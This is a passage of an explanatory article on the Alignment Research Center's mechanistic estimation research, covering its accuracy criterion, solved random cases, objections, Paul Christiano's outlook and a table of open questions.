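$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x(M_\theta(c,x))\big].$$

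The right-hand side is the mean squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. The context prevents the explanation from just containing the answer, because one explanation has to work for many different questions about the network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. This term has no formal definition. Suppose the structure suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator computes 100 of the $2^n$ possible outputs and finds that all are 1. A sampling method would answer 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because the structure gives no reason to expect the other outputs to be 1.

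The intuition is that any large discrepancy has a cause. Suppose a circuit would output 1 on 50% of inputs if its gates were independent, but actually does so on 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. If shared inputs cause the difference, an explanation can identify them. If instead the difference is an accident and only ten input bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

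A stronger version requires that a second program can find the explanation by observing training, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. This version matters in practice because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the general conjecture is bold. It implies that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

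A mechanistic estimator would also have to match more advanced sampling methods, such as importance sampling, because we can treat the sampler as the network and its random draws as the input. So far, importance sampling has beaten the Alignment Research Center's alternatives on small language models, at least by the original measure.

### Evidence for the principle

The solved cases are random problems. The Alignment Research Center reports methods that match sampling for the share of directions on the positive side of many random planes, the probability that a random logical formula is true, and the permanents of random matrices with entries of +1 and −1. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents the approach these methods share. Wide random networks are another solved case.

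The method for planes resembles covariance propagation. It starts with a function that is 1 everywhere and multiplies it by one condition at a time, each time replacing the product with the closest polynomial of limited degree. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. The method also gives the probability that every ReLU in a random layer outputs zero.

None of these cases uses an explanation, because random weights have no selected structure to explain. The cases are good evidence that calculation can compete with sampling, but they only weakly suggest that explanations of trained networks exist or are easy to find.

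A more relevant test is a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. It plans to use an explanation that contains the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network. It believes a program could learn the coefficients during training, but as of 2025 it had only partly solved how to turn them into an estimate.

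### Objections

Matching sampling is too weak a standard for rare failures. When the budget is too small for sampling to find a failure, an estimator that always returns zero beats sampling and so satisfies the inequality, as with the rare events in random networks. The Alignment Research Center expects methods that match sampling everywhere to do much better on structured networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

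The estimator also does not check the explanation it is given. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable when an honest program monitors training, because the error is then small on average over training runs. It would not be acceptable for a certificate from a developer who could choose the explanation. A version with verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the number of weights in the network.

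The most serious doubt is whether anyone can find the explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the director of the Alignment Research Center, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He estimates that the organisation has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months.

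### Results that would settle the open questions

*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* distinguishes three research settings: random problems, worst-case problems with an ideal explanation, and trained networks for which a program learns an explanation during training. It also states a conjecture, about explanations for logical formulas, that would test the second setting. Wu and colleagues add very deep random networks and inputs known only through examples.

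| Open question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Can a loss make independent features capture the tail? | A loss, computed without samples, whose fitted model gives roughly correct probabilities for rare failures planted in test networks |
| Can one method escape the consistency dilemma? | An efficient estimator that answers about $1/(2N)$ for the hard functions and about 0 for self-checks that never fail, or a proof that none exists |
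| Does every logical formula have a usable short explanation? | A proof for all formulas, or a family of formulas for which no short explanation lets an estimator match sampling |
| Can calculation match sampling in very deep random networks? | A method that does so as depth grows in proportion to width, or a proof that none can |
| Can a program learn explanations during training? | A method that matches sampling on networks with every layer trained, with the explanation taking no more than a constant factor longer to find than the weights |
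| Can these methods work without a formula for the input distribution? | A method that matches sampling when the only information about the inputs is a set of examples |
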